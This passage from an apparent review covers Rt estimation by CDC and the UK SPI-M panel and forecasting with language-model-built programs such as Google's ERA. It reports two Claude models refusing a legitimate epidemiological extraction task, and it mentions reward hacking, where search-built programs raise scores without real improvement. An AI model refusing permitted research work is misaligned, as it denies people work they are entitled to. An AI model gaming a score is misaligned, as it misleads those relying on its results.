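These categories discourage readers from treating 1.01 as a firm sign of growth, but the middle one, "not changing", can mislead. Suppose one state has an estimated Rt of 1.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and another has 1.10 with a standard deviation of 0.20. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the probability of growth is 98% in the first state and 69% in the second. The first is labelled "growing" and the second "not changing", although the second has the higher central estimate. "Not changing" can mean that infections are steady or that the data are too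 weak to tell. The category is also too broad for some decisions. In the earlier school example for North West England, the threshold for delaying reopening was a 36% chance of growth, and "not changing" includes probabilities above and below that.

CDC publishes no category when there is too little disease to measure, which it defines as no visits for the disease on more than 20% of dates in the past eight weeks (at least 12 days). It also withholds estimates when reporting problems persist or the model fails its reliability checks.

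In *Detection of Real-Time Changes in Direction of COVID-19 Transmission* (2024), Richard, Susswein and colleagues compared the published categories with final visit counts for the summer of 2024. The clearest example was New Mexico. By 10 May, hospitals there had reported 99 COVID-19 visits for the past week, an apparent fall of 24% from 130 a week earlier. CDC still classed the state as "growing" because its model allowed for missing reports, and the final count for that week was 141. The pipeline was less useful at the end of the wave. New Mexico's category first became "declining" on 6 September, when reported visits had already dropped from 489 to 304, so it confirmed the decline but gave no early notice of it.

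In the results published by Richard and colleagues, the category on 18 October was "declining" or "likely declining" in 37 of the 51 jurisdictions and "growing" in none, but "not changing" for the United States as a whole. EpiNow2 estimated each state independently, so the model did not force the state and national results to agree.

### CDC's replacement for EpiNow2

By June 2026 CDC had replaced EpiNow2 with a generalized additive model, a type of regression that fits smooth curves to data. EpiNow2 took too much computing time to cover areas smaller than states. The new model produces estimates for health service areas, which are groups of counties that share hospitals, and builds the state estimates from these local estimates.

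The model corrects recent counts for missing reports, forecasts visits for the next two weeks, and shifts the whole curve back by the average delay from infection to visit. It then applies the renewal equation. Shifting the curve is quick, but Gostic and colleagues found it less accurate than deconvolution. CDC compared how well the new model and EpiNow2 predicted visits one week ahead in the 2024–25 season, and the new model did as well or better. This comparison is stronger evidence for the model's forecasts than for its Rt estimates.

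Software now does some of the work that reviewers used to do. It scans for sudden changes in the total number of visits each area reports. The model also compares visits for a disease with visits for everything else. Suppose an area has 100 COVID-19 visits and 10,000 others, and a hospital that accounts for a tenth of both stops reporting. The counts drop to 90 and 9,000, so the ratio is still 1%. A model that used only the COVID-19 count would register the missing reports as a 10% fall in COVID-19 visits. The correction fails if the hospital's share of the area's COVID-19 visits is much larger or smaller than its share of other visits.

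The model also uses data from neighbouring areas in each area's estimate, giving more weight to places linked by commuting. This makes the estimates more stable where cases are few, but it also pulls each small area's estimate towards the average of its surroundings. A town with an isolated outbreak may therefore look more like its neighbours than it should until enough cases accumulate.

The service was still running in November 2026. CDC's public page, *Current Epidemic Trends (Based on Rt)*, states that staff review the data by hand every week and occasionally exclude implausible values. Other organisations republish the results. In April 2026, for example, ACCIDDA's *CDC Epidemic Trends and Rt snapshots for AZ, CO, NM, and UT* repeated CDC's categories for four western states.

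Staff also individually review estimates that are unusually high or low, seem unstable or have very wide uncertainty. Focusing on these cases keeps the work manageable as the number of areas grows, but it can miss wrong estimates that look ordinary. In the earlier example of expanded testing, the estimate of 1.045 would not stand out, although the true Rt was 0.95. CDC plans to add a warning to its page if a new variant or a change in access to care makes such an error likely, but staff would have to learn of the change from a source other than the visit counts.

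### The British panel

Most countries used fewer models than the UK. Switzerland took its official estimates from ETH Zurich's system, described in *Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2*. According to Manley and colleagues, Norway and Germany's Robert Koch Institute each relied on one model, while government advisers in New Zealand and Italy compared several without formally combining them.

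From early 2021 the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) and the academic modellers of SPI-M ran a joint weekly process to estimate the reproduction number. They drew on 15 models, ranging from EpiEstim to simulations of individual people, though they did not use every model each week. Teams submitted their results, and UKHSA staff used software from a defence laboratory to combine them. The modellers then met to explain their estimates and discuss the differences. They could exclude a model for that week only for a clear error or implausible behaviour. A second group, which included policy officials, approved the final range for publication.

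Each team submitted five percentiles for R. The software took the median as the model's estimate. For the standard deviation, it took the distance from the median to the 5th or the 95th percentile, whichever was larger, and divided it by 1.645. A model with a median of 1.00 and percentiles of 0.90 and 1.12 therefore had a standard deviation of 0.12/1.645, or 0.073. (Very skewed results needed a further correction.) The software then fitted a random-effects model, a standard tool for pooling medical trials:

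estimate from model i = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

Here μ is the average across models, uᵢ is how much model i differs from that average because of its structure and assumptions, and eᵢ is the error that the model's own standard deviation describes. Every model had equal weight. The panel published the 90% confidence interval for μ, rounded outwards to one decimal place, so 0.91 to 1.07 became 0.9 to 1.1.

That interval measures uncertainty about the models' average, not about R. Suppose the models are independent and their estimates have a standard deviation of 0.12. With four models the interval extends 0.10 on either side of the average, and with 16 models only 0.05. If all the models use the same wrong generation interval, adding more models narrows the interval around the average without moving the average closer to the true R. Rounding the ends outwards offsets some of this false precision, but how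 much depends on where they fall before rounding.

Manley and colleagues tested whether the choice of weights mattered on two dates in 2021. One alternative gave equal weight to each type of data, and another gave equal weight to each type of model.

| Method | 6 April 2021 | 14 September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Every model equal (published) | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.91 to 1.07 |
| Every data type equal | 0.82 to 0.93 | 0.86 to 1.04 |
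| Every model type equal | 0.80 to 0.94 | 0.90 to 1.07 |
| Only models fitted to cases | 0.81 to 0.90 | 0.98 to 1.15 |
| Only models fitted to hospital data | 0.78 to 1.02 | 0.80 to 0.93 |
| Only models fitted to both | 0.74 to 1.00 | 0.72 to 1.12 |

The weights made little difference. After rounding, all three ways of combining the full set of models gave 0.8 to 1.0 in April, and in September they differed only in the lower bound, which was 0.8 or 0.9. The choice of data mattered much more in September because the case and hospital models disagreed, as described earlier. The published range suggested that R was close to 1 and did not show this disagreement. Officials at the weekly meeting could hear about the disagreement and its possible causes, but members of the public who saw only the range could not.

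The number of models mattered only when it was very small. Manley and colleagues recalculated the range for April to December 2021 using only the models that government staff ran themselves. The results had wider intervals but were similar for most of the period. They differed noticeably in July, when the group shrank to four models one week and two the next. The researchers conclude that the method is robust with more than five models, so a health agency would not need all 15.

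They also found that published R rose and fell with the rate of change in cases, with a rank correlation above 0.8 in both the Delta and Omicron waves once they shifted the dates to get the best match. This correlation is weak evidence of accuracy, because many of the models used the same case counts to estimate R.

### Human forecasts of Rt

In the British panel, experts judged the models' output, whereas a 2021 forecasting competition used human judgement as an input to a model. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, invited experts and members of the public to make weekly forecasts from 24 May to 16 August.

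Participants could forecast cases and deaths directly, or forecast Rt. Those who chose Rt started from EpiNow2's estimate and could change it for the past two weeks and the next four. The software used the renewal equation to turn their values into a forecast of cases, which they could preview and revise. It then multiplied the cases by a fixed fatality ratio, with a delay, to forecast deaths. Participants could not see the forecast of deaths or change the ratio.

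The researchers combined the participants' forecasts and compared them with those of the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which pooled forecasts from about ten models each week. They scored the forecasts on an ordinary and a logarithmic scale, with penalties for missing the outcome and for being too vague. Errors near the peak dominate the ordinary scale because case numbers are largest there, while the logarithmic scale measures errors in proportion to the outcome. The table gives scores for forecasts two weeks ahead, with the Hub's score set to 1 and lower scores being better.

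| Approach | Cases, ordinary scale | Cases, log scale | Deaths, ordinary scale | Deaths, log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People forecast directly | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| People forecast Rt | 1.20 | 0.93 | 2.10 | 1.98 |
| Both combined | 1.05 | 0.91 | 1.06 | 0.97 |

For cases, forecasting through Rt was about 17% worse than direct forecasting on one scale and slightly better on the other, so neither was clearly better. For deaths, the Rt forecasts were about twice as bad. The software estimated the fatality ratio from the previous four weeks and kept it constant, but vaccination, the Delta variant and a shift towards younger patients were probably changing it quickly. People who forecast deaths directly could allow for these changes. The experiment did not separate the effect of the fixed ratio from the effect of hiding the death forecast from participants, but both prevented them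 from correcting the model where it was most likely to be wrong.

Expertise improved the forecasts only a little. Of the 90 participants, 21 reported professional experience in infectious disease modelling or a related field. For cases, the experts' combined 90% intervals contained the outcome in 10 of 13 weeks, compared with 7 of 13 for the other participants. The experts' forecasts of deaths scored better than the other participants' on the ordinary scale but worse on the logarithmic scale. Pooling both groups gave better scores than either group alone.

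At least half of the participants submitted only once, and the researchers themselves made 22% of the forecasts. The participants' pooled forecasts were part of the Hub's combined forecast, so the two look more alike than they otherwise would. Bosse and colleagues did not score EpiNow2's unadjusted estimate alongside the human versions, so the study does not show whether people improved on the software. They also scored forecasts of cases and deaths, not estimates of Rt.

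### What reviewers catch and what review costs

The records of these systems describe several kinds of problem that people dealt with before publication.

| Problem | Who dealt with it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital stops or starts reporting | CDC | Drop odd values, leave the hospital out or withhold the estimate |
| An estimate is extreme, unstable or very uncertain | CDC | Examine it by hand and withhold it if it seems unreliable |
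| A model's output contains a clear error or makes no epidemiological sense | British panel | Exclude the model for that week |
| A forecast is zero for every week | Bosse and colleagues | Delete it before combining forecasts |

Changed definitions are another reason to have a person read the notes that come with the data. In August 2022 Johns Hopkins University, whose counts many pipelines used, changed its definition of a UK COVID-19 death from a death within 28 days of a positive test to a death with COVID-19 on the death certificate. The new definition gave higher numbers on average, and the university revised its past data to match. If it had applied the new definition only to new deaths, an unattended pipeline would have produced estimates showing a rise in transmission.

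Most of the problems in the table produce visible signs, and CDC has already automated part of the search for them. Reviewers are harder to replace when the numbers look normal even though there is a problem.

Review also takes time, but it is only part of the delay. The R that the British panel published on 21 April 2021 described 6 April. At an R of 1.2 and five days per round of infection, new infections grow by 73% in those 15 days. The panel chose a date two weeks in the past mainly because infections take time to appear in the data and some models could not estimate anything more recent. CDC reviewed its estimates weekly and still published them three days after its last day of data.

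Staff time is a larger constraint. Manley and colleagues describe the British process as resource-intensive and dependent on outside academics, and UKHSA wanted to use fewer models once the emergency had passed. EpiForecasts did not have the staff time for daily review. An agency can save effort by reviewing fewer places or only unusual results, but either choice leaves some estimates unchecked.

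Reviewers can also share mistaken expectations. In the 2021 competition, nearly everyone underestimated the growth in cases at first. Cases then peaked on 17 July, and the participants' pooled forecasts and the Hub's were all much too high for the next three weeks. A model that had predicted the sudden fall would probably have looked wrong to a panel of experts in mid-July, and a rule against implausible behaviour might have excluded it. Starting from the software's estimate may also discourage people from moving far from it, a possibility Bosse and colleagues suggest studying.

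### The missing evidence on accuracy

None of these studies measured whether review makes estimates of Rt more accurate. In New Mexico, the early warning of growth came from an automatic correction for missing reports. Richard and colleagues did not compare the published categories with what CDC would have published without its weekly checks. Manley and colleagues compared ways of weighting the models, but did not compare the results before and after the meeting. They call for an unbiased method of scoring individual models.

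EpiForecasts and CDC used the same package, but EpiForecasts, which unlike CDC had no daily review, published nonsensical estimates. This is consistent with review being helpful, but CDC also had better data, which alone could explain much of the difference. CDC had one fairly stable data source covering 52 areas, while EpiForecasts had thousands of datasets from health systems with different rules.

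Testing directly what expert review adds would take fairly little work. An agency could save each week's automatic results before anyone reviewed them, then score the automatic and reviewed nowcasts against the final counts. To test the review of Rt estimates, it could give reviewers simulated epidemics with hidden faults, such as a backlog or a wrong generation interval, and count the faults they found and the sound estimates they rejected. CDC's EpiNow2 pipeline already stored the output and log of every run, so much of the material for the first test may exist.

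There is even less evidence about AI tools in everyday public health work. *The Current Roles of AI in Public Health Practice* (Harrison, 2026) reviewed reports of how professionals in high-income countries had used such tools. The search covered January 2020 to July 2025 and found 5,400 records, of which only eight qualified. Three were about chatbots, two about symptom checking, two about evidence synthesis, and one about using machine learning to forecast demand for health services. Most did not evaluate effectiveness robustly, and their results were mixed.

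The review excluded outbreaks, so it cannot show how often health agencies have used AI to estimate Rt during an epidemic or how well that worked. It also counted only documented uses, and an analyst who asks a chatbot to write an EpiNow2 script would not normally publish a report about it. Harrison recommends that public health teams evaluate new AI tools and publish the results to help other teams decide which to adopt.

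## Live forecasting trials of AI-built models

Every winter, research teams send CDC weekly forecasts of influenza hospital admissions, and CDC later scores them against the actual counts. In the 2025–26 season, Google entered forecasts from programs that a language model had written, and they beat CDC's combined forecast. This is the strongest evidence so far that software can take over part of a modeller's work, but the trial scored only forecasts of admissions, not estimates of Rt.

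### How the search works

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), which treats forecasting as a search for the program with the best score. Researchers give a language model a description of the task, the past data and the scoring rule. The language model writes a forecasting program in Python, and ERA runs it on past weeks and scores the results. A search algorithm then picks one of the programs written so far, and the language model rewrites it, guided by its score. The new program joins the collection, and the cycle repeats. For COVID-19 admissions, each search went through 2,000 programs.

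If ERA always rewrote the best program, it could get stuck on an approach with little room for improvement. It therefore picks the program with the highest value of

rank + (1/n) × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this program)

Here n is the number of programs so far, and rank runs from 0 for the worst program to 1 for the best. A program's visit count is one plus the number of its descendants. If there are 100 programs with 400 visits in total, a program with a rank of 0.95 and 19 visits scores 0.95 + 0.01 = 0.96. A program with a rank of 0.90 and one visit scores 0.90 + 0.10 = 1.00, so the language model rewrites that one next.

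The researchers compared 128 steps of the search with the best of 1,000 separate attempts by the same language model at a flu forecasting task. The search did better with all five language models tested. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, its error score was 72.7, compared with 92.4 for the best separate attempt. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the scores were 84.6 and 85.0, a smaller difference than the usual variation between runs. These scores come from the same weeks that ERA used to choose its programs, so they don't show how well the programs would forecast new weeks.

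The researchers also gave ERA short descriptions of eight methods that rival teams had used for COVID-19, and six of the resulting programs beat the originals. They then used a language model to compare pairs of methods and ERA to combine the best parts of each. One successful hybrid joined a model that estimates Rt through the renewal equation with a statistical model that extends recent trends.

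### The scoring rule

CDC's COVID-19 challenge requires 23 percentiles for each forecast, which make up a median and 11 prediction intervals. The scoring rule, the weighted interval score (WIS), rewards intervals that are narrow but still contain the outcome. For a single interval the score is

width + (2/α) × distance from the interval to the outcome

where α is the share of outcomes that the interval should miss, and the distance is zero if the outcome falls inside. Lower scores are better. Take two 80% intervals, for which α is 0.2 and the multiplier is 10:

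| Forecast interval | Score if 110 people are admitted | Score if 150 people are admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 90 to 130 | 40 | 240 |
| 60 to 160 | 100 | 100 |

The narrow forecast wins if it is right and loses badly if it isn't, so a forecaster gains nothing in the long run by exaggerating or hiding uncertainty. The full score combines K intervals with the error of the median m, given an outcome y:

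WIS = [½ × |y − m| + sum of (α/2 × interval score)] / (K + ½)

On the ordinary scale, large states dominate the average score, just as weeks near the peak did in the 2021 forecasting competition. A log scale removes this imbalance, and Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, found that using one prevented reward hacking, in which a program improves its score without getting better at the real task. On the ordinary scale, for example, a search might gain more from a slightly better forecast for California than from much better forecasts for a dozen small states.

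### The retrospective test and its weakness

Aygün's team first tested ERA on the 2024–25 COVID-19 season, using data from May 2025. For each forecasting period, ERA chose a program by its performance over the previous six weeks. Its average WIS was 26, about 10% better than the 29 for CDC's ensemble of the competing teams' forecasts. In a separate test, 14 of ERA's methods beat the ensemble on three forecast dates in April 2025. That is weaker evidence, because with more than 30 methods and overlapping forecast periods, some may have won by luck.

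The comparison was also not quite fair. Aygün and colleagues used counts as of 1 May 2025, which included hospitals' late reports and corrections, whereas the competing teams had only the data available each week. In New Mexico in May 2024, for example, COVID-19 visits appeared to be falling until late reports showed a rise. A model tested later on final data would start from the rise, which live forecasters could not yet see. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026) is named after this problem.

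Revisions to American admission counts are usually small, so the advantage may have been small too, but ERA led by only three points. In the blog post *Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting* (2025), a University of Virginia forecaster called the result intriguing but withheld judgement, because models that look strong on historical data have often failed in real time. The forecaster wrote that success in live conditions would be a genuine step forward.

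Language models bring a further problem, because their training text may include news reports and papers about the epidemic they are supposed to predict. Hiding the later case counts does not remove that information. A live test avoids both problems because the outcome doesn't exist yet.

### The 2025–26 season

Google submitted live forecasts to CDC's flu challenge from its opening in November 2025, predicting up to four weeks ahead for every state. It later joined CDC's challenges for COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). CDC (2026) included Google's entry, FluEns, among the forecasts it published in January, so these predictions were public before the hospital admissions occurred.

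ERA produced several forecasting programs for each disease, and the researchers combined them into an ensemble. Martinson and colleagues report that this ensemble consistently matched or outperformed CDC's ensembles, which pool forecasts from dozens of human teams.

| Disease | Result for Google's forecasts | Source of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza | First of 39 models; CDC's ensemble came 7th | CDC's evaluation after the season |
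| COVID-19 | At or near the top by April 2026 | Public leaderboard |
| RSV | Similarly strong | Google's internal analysis |

The COVID-19 and RSV results come from Google Research (2026). Nicholas Reich, the biostatistician who runs the public leaderboards, is also a consultant on Google's project and one of Martinson's co-authors. The flu result is the best supported because CDC scored the forecasts itself. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) covers forecasts made from 22 November to 20 May. Thirty-four teams entered 53 models, and CDC ranked the 39 that submitted at least three-quarters of the required forecasts. Shamsi (2026) announced Google's first place the same day in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations*.

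If CDC's ensemble came seventh, five models besides Google's also beat it, so a model could beat the ensemble without ERA. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that no type of model was consistently best from season to season, while CDC's ensemble stayed among the top performers. Google's system has one season of live results, and its rank doesn't show how large its lead was.

An average over a season can also hide poor performance in the weeks that matter most. Flu admissions peaked in the last week of December at more than 40,000. CDC found that forecasts generally got worse when trends were changing quickly. The intervals of its own ensemble missed both the rise in late December and the fall in mid-January, and even the 95% intervals were too narrow. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) reports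 similar trouble in a live trial of conventional models. Many of the models predicted that hospital admissions for severe respiratory infections would start to fall in late January, but the decline began in mid-February.

### Why combining programs helps

CDC's ensemble takes the median of the teams' forecasts, so one extreme forecast has little effect. If five models predict 90, 100, 105, 120 and 300 admissions, the median is 105 and the mean is 143.

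Combining models also cancels some of their errors, but only if the models make different ones. Suppose n models have equally large errors of typical size σ, and the correlation between any two is ρ. The typical error of their average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging ten models cuts the error by 47% when the correlation between their errors is 0.2, but by only 9% when it is 0.8. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) therefore argues that forecasters should build models to be independent as well as accurate.

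This matters for ERA because one system wrote all its programs. Martinson and colleagues describe the programs as methodologically diverse, which should make shared mistakes less likely. But programs with very different code can still make the same mistake if they are all trained on the same incorrect admission counts.

### What people still decided

ERA automated the writing and testing of code, but people had already made many of the choices that an epidemiologist would want to examine. The table shows these choices for the COVID-19 test, as the 2025 paper describes them.

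| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| What to predict, how far ahead and in what format | CDC |
| How to score forecasts | CDC's challenge, whose rule the researchers adopted |
| Which data to use | Researchers: past admissions and state populations |
| What to do about missing reports | Researchers: replace them with zeros |
| Which existing methods to start from | Researchers, using fixed criteria |
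| Which new ideas to try | Language models, with some filtering by researchers |
| Writing and rewriting the code | Language model |
| Which program to use each week | ERA, by its score over the previous six weeks |
| Whether the code followed the requested method | Researchers, by reading it |

The researchers replaced missing values with zeros so that ERA could find programs that ran without errors. In the resulting data, a missing report looks the same as a report of no admissions. The search might produce programs that ignore some of these zeros, but only if ignoring them improves the score. In a real outbreak, someone who knows which hospitals have stopped reporting could fix the data at the start.

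By the live season, Google had automated part of the last check, using a judge that examined whether each program kept to the scientific theory it was supposed to use. Without such a check, a search for better scores can gradually turn an epidemic model into a different kind of model. The judge can confirm that a program contains a renewal equation, but not that the equation's generation interval is right for the disease.

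### Other language-model forecasters

Most other systems use a language model to add information missing from case counts. PandemicLLM (2025), from Johns Hopkins and Duke universities, is the best known. According to BioTechniques' *AI tool for forecasting infectious disease risk*, it converts several kinds of data into a form that a language model can process. Lauren Gardner, one of its developers, says in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Artificial intelligence reimagines infectious disease forecasting* that earlier models worked when conditions were stable, but "we were terrible at predicting the outcomes" when variants emerged or policies changed. PandemicLLM outperformed existing methods in a retrospective test on the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States. The test does not show how well it would have performed at the time, with unrevised counts and a language model trained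 before the events.

*Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) describes GABLE, which combines a conventional epidemic model with a language model that estimates how much contact people will have each week. GABLE had an average WIS of 1,298, compared with 2,443 for the same kind of model using mobility data. Each forecast used only information available up to that week, which removes one advantage of hindsight. GABLE's largest errors in predicting behaviour came when a future policy change was not yet known.

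Chae, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Curve Fitting*, forecast hand, foot and mouth disease in Hong Kong and at a hospital in eastern China. Their language model reads school calendars, weather and official bulletins and gives each week a "transmission impact score" from −1 to 1. A second program combines the score with past cases. In the retrospective test, its 90% intervals contained 85% to 100% of outcomes, and its central forecasts were about as accurate as those of strong competing models. One input labels a week as a peak if its count is in the top 10% of the full series. If that series includes later weeks, the label contains information that a live forecaster would not have.

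The newest of these systems, *EpiGuard* (2026), uses a language model to weigh evidence, chooses among several forecasting models and writes a report. In a case study on past data, it used 12 weeks of counts to predict the next four and detected a rise in cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection, before the official outbreak notice. One successful case doesn't show how often the system would raise a false alarm, which a health department would need to know before relying on its warnings.

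| System | Type of test | What the language model contributes |
|---|---|---|
| ERA, 2024–25 | Retrospective, with revised data | Forecasting programs |
| ERA, 2025–26 | Live | Forecasting programs |
| PandemicLLM | Retrospective | The forecast itself |
| GABLE | Information limited to each forecast week | Estimates of contact between people |
| Chae and colleagues | Retrospective | A weekly score for outside influences |
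| *EpiGuard* | Retrospective | Choice of model, and a written report |

### What accurate forecasts show about Rt

A model whose forecasts keep scoring well on a log scale must have a good estimate of how fast admissions are growing or shrinking, because an error in the growth rate builds up over time. After h days, the forecast's error on that scale is the difference between the forecast and true growth rates times h. If the model forecasts growth of 5% a day and the true rate is 3%, its forecast is about 32% too high after two weeks.

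Estimating Rt requires a generation interval, which forecast scores don't test and many good forecasting models don't contain. For example, a simple statistical model might predict next week's admissions as 1.5 times this week's minus 0.5 times last week's. If admissions rise from 100 to 120, it sensibly predicts 130. Like the renewal equation, this formula adds up weighted past counts, but its weights sum to 1 whether the epidemic is growing or shrinking, so their sum can't be Rt. The weight of −0.5 also can't describe infectiousness, because that would mean last week's patients prevent infections.

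The two methods that appeared most often in ERA's successful COVID-19 hybrids do not estimate Rt. One is a statistical model that extends the last six weeks of data, and the other predicts from averages for the time of year. Some hybrids did include a model that estimates Rt, but the search kept whatever improved the forecast of admissions. If the Rt estimate was too high and another part of the program corrected for it, the score would not show the error.

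EpiGuard's case study, cyclosporiasis, is an extreme example. People catch the disease from contaminated food or water and do not normally pass it directly to others, so its reproduction number is close to zero even during a large outbreak. A program can still forecast the cases well. If someone entered the rising case counts into EpiEstim, it would report an Rt above 1, and the accurate forecasts might seem to support that estimate.

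Short-range forecasts also provide little information about current transmission. Because hospital visits lag infections, most of the people who will go to hospital with COVID-19 next week are already infected. A forecaster can predict their number correctly even if transmission has just stopped.

A poor forecast does not prove that the Rt estimate was wrong either. A correct estimate can lead to a wrong forecast if behaviour changes afterwards, as in the earlier example of a school closure. Forecasts are still worth checking because Rt has no observed value to compare estimates against, and a model whose forecasts keep missing in the same direction while conditions are stable probably has an error in its delays or growth rate.

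### Which question each output answers

| Output | Policy question | How soon anyone can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of admissions | How many beds and staff will hospitals need? | Within weeks |
| Growth rate or trend category | Are infections rising or falling? | Partly, as late reports arrive |
| Rt | How much transmission must measures prevent? | Never directly |
| Comparison of scenarios | What would happen if schools closed? | Only for the option the government chooses |

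A hospital manager deciding whether to cancel operations can use Google's forecasts without knowing Rt. CDC now offers something similar for local planning. According to WSB-TV's *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever* (2026), a website from October 2026 uses the agency's trend estimates to identify state-level peaks two to three weeks earlier than previous approaches did. CDC said the website can help officials plan for healthcare demand and direct resources.

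A minister deciding whether to close schools needs to know what effect closing them would have, and a forecasting model trained on admissions can't show that. The model may learn that flu admissions usually fall in January. That improves the forecast, but it does not show whether the cause is the school holidays, growing immunity or fewer gatherings after New Year. Only a fall caused by the holidays would suggest that closing schools works.

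### Seasonal diseases and new outbreaks

ERA's COVID-19 training data went back to August 2020, which gives more than 200 weekly counts for each of 52 states and territories. Another retrospective study, *Large language models as versatile predictive engines for notifiable infectious diseases* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), used 16 years of monthly reports from China. But in the first weeks of a new outbreak, forecasters have no earlier seasons to average and perhaps a handful of counts from one district.

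Scarce data are especially a problem for a system that tries thousands of programs. In ERA's COVID-19 test, six weeks of results gave 1,248 forecasts for judging each program, because each program made four forecasts a week for each of 52 places. If an outbreak in a single district has produced only six weekly counts, and 2,000 programs with no skill each guess whether cases will go up or down, each program has a 1 in 64 chance of guessing all six correctly. About 31 of them would therefore have a perfect record. The search would choose one of these, and its next forecast would be no better than a coin toss.

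The RSV trial partly tested this. Martinson and colleagues report that the system performed well despite having little past data on RSV admissions, a situation they call a "cold start". This result is encouraging for places and diseases with short records. But RSV comes back every winter, doctors know how it spreads, and hospitals across the country report it in a standard way. With a new disease, the number of cases, the generation interval and the definition of a case may all be uncertain at once.

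Control measures also make forecasts harder to judge. In an ordinary flu season, governments seldom respond to a forecast with measures strong enough to change the outcome, so a forecast's score reflects the forecaster's skill fairly well. But suppose a model predicts 500 hospital admissions from a new outbreak, officials close schools and isolate patients, and only 200 people are admitted. The forecast would score badly, even if 500 people would have been admitted without the measures.

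## Tests of language models on epidemiological analysis

Researchers have mostly tested language models on the separate steps behind an Rt estimate, such as finding parameters in the literature and writing the code. Nobody can score an agent's estimate itself against later counts in the way that CDC scored Google's forecasts.

### Finding parameters in the literature

Rt estimates for a new outbreak usually use a generation interval from studies of earlier outbreaks. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) tests whether language models can collect such values. The researchers built AgentSLR, a workflow in which a model screens papers and records each estimate it finds with its unit, uncertainty range and population. They compared its records with those that epidemiologists in the Pathogen Epidemiology Review Group at Imperial College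 London had extracted by hand for published reviews. The test set contains 16,248 papers, and 3,808 parameter records from research on Ebola, Lassa fever, SARS and Zika.

The researchers scored three things separately: whether a model noticed that a paper contained a certain kind of parameter, whether it produced the right number of records, and whether the fields in those records were correct. Each score is an F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's output that is correct) with recall (the share of the reviewers' data that the model found):

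F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Model | Noticing a parameter | Number of records | Contents of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores probably understate what the best systems can do now. All five models were better at detecting a parameter than at recording it correctly.

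Models also extracted the wrong number of records. gpt-oss-120b produced only 47% as many records as the reviewers, while nearly two-thirds of GPT-5.2's records were surplus. Suppose a paper estimates R at 1.8 before patients began isolating and 0.7 afterwards. A model that records too little may keep only the 0.7 and present it as the disease's reproduction number, while one that records too much may add a third value that the paper quotes from an older study. Experts who examined AgentSLR's output reported this failure to separate new findings from cited ones as a recurring problem.

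Those experts were six epidemiologists who checked samples of gpt-oss-120b's output against the papers and submitted 62 forms on parameters. The model's precision in detecting reproduction numbers was 1.00, meaning that whenever it marked a paper as containing one, the expert agreed. This score doesn't measure whether the model copied the value correctly. The researchers don't say how many of the 62 forms involved a reproduction number. If ten did, a system that is right 74% of the time would still have a 5% chance of a perfect score.

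The corresponding score was 0.62 for delays in human infection, the group of parameters that includes the serial interval, so more than a third of the model's marks for the intervals needed to estimate Rt were wrong.

The experts scored the accuracy of the extracted details across all parameters together. They found 81% of values and 96% of units correct, but only 71% of locations and 49% of population groups. If these errors are independent, value, unit and location are all correct in about 55% of records, and the share cannot be above 71%. (An automatic comparison had scored the values at only 0.14 to 0.23, probably in part because it treated the same number in a different format as a mistake.)

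Serial intervals tend to be shorter once patients isolate, so a model can accurately copy an interval measured before or after isolation began and still supply the wrong one for the current outbreak. This kind of error is especially troublesome for Rt because the number itself looks plausible.

The researchers estimate that a review of one disease takes 385 hours of human work and took AgentSLR 20 hours. The experts rated its work on parameters at 4.2 out of 7, where 4 means usable with moderate supervision. Extracting data takes a person about 30 minutes a paper, or 198 hours for an average review of 395 papers. If correcting the system's draft took five minutes a paper, the same work would take 33 hours. When people screened the abstracts and left only the full texts to the model, screening recall rose from 0.81 to 0.92.

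The researchers could not test Claude Opus 4.5 or Sonnet 4.5 because both refused the task. The researchers attribute the refusals to safety filters that react to epidemiological terms. A health department that relies on one model could face similar refusals during an outbreak, although a newer Claude model later carried out epidemic modelling tasks in another experiment.

### Writing the code

After an agent chooses its parameters, the next step is to write code that estimates Rt. *LLM Epidemiological Code Composition* (2025), from epiforecasts, the group behind EpiNow2, is the most direct test of this step. It covers two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and uses synthetic COVID-19 data.

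| Task | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Open choice | Estimate Rt from daily cases by any method |
| Fixed method | Estimate Rt from daily cases with the renewal equation |
| Realistic surveillance | Add weekday effects, changing ascertainment and overdispersed counts |
| Several data sources | Fit one Rt curve to cases, hospital admissions and deaths together |

The models had to write each program in five ways: in plain R, in three general-purpose statistical tools (Stan, PyMC and Turing), and with EpiAware, a toolkit of ready-made parts for epidemic models. Three runs of every combination gave 2 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 120 programs.

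The study assesses whether each program runs separately from whether it is correct. A script first records whether the program runs. Experts who don't know which model wrote it then compare it with a reference solution and classify each difference as an equivalent alternative, a minor error, a major error or a fundamental misunderstanding.

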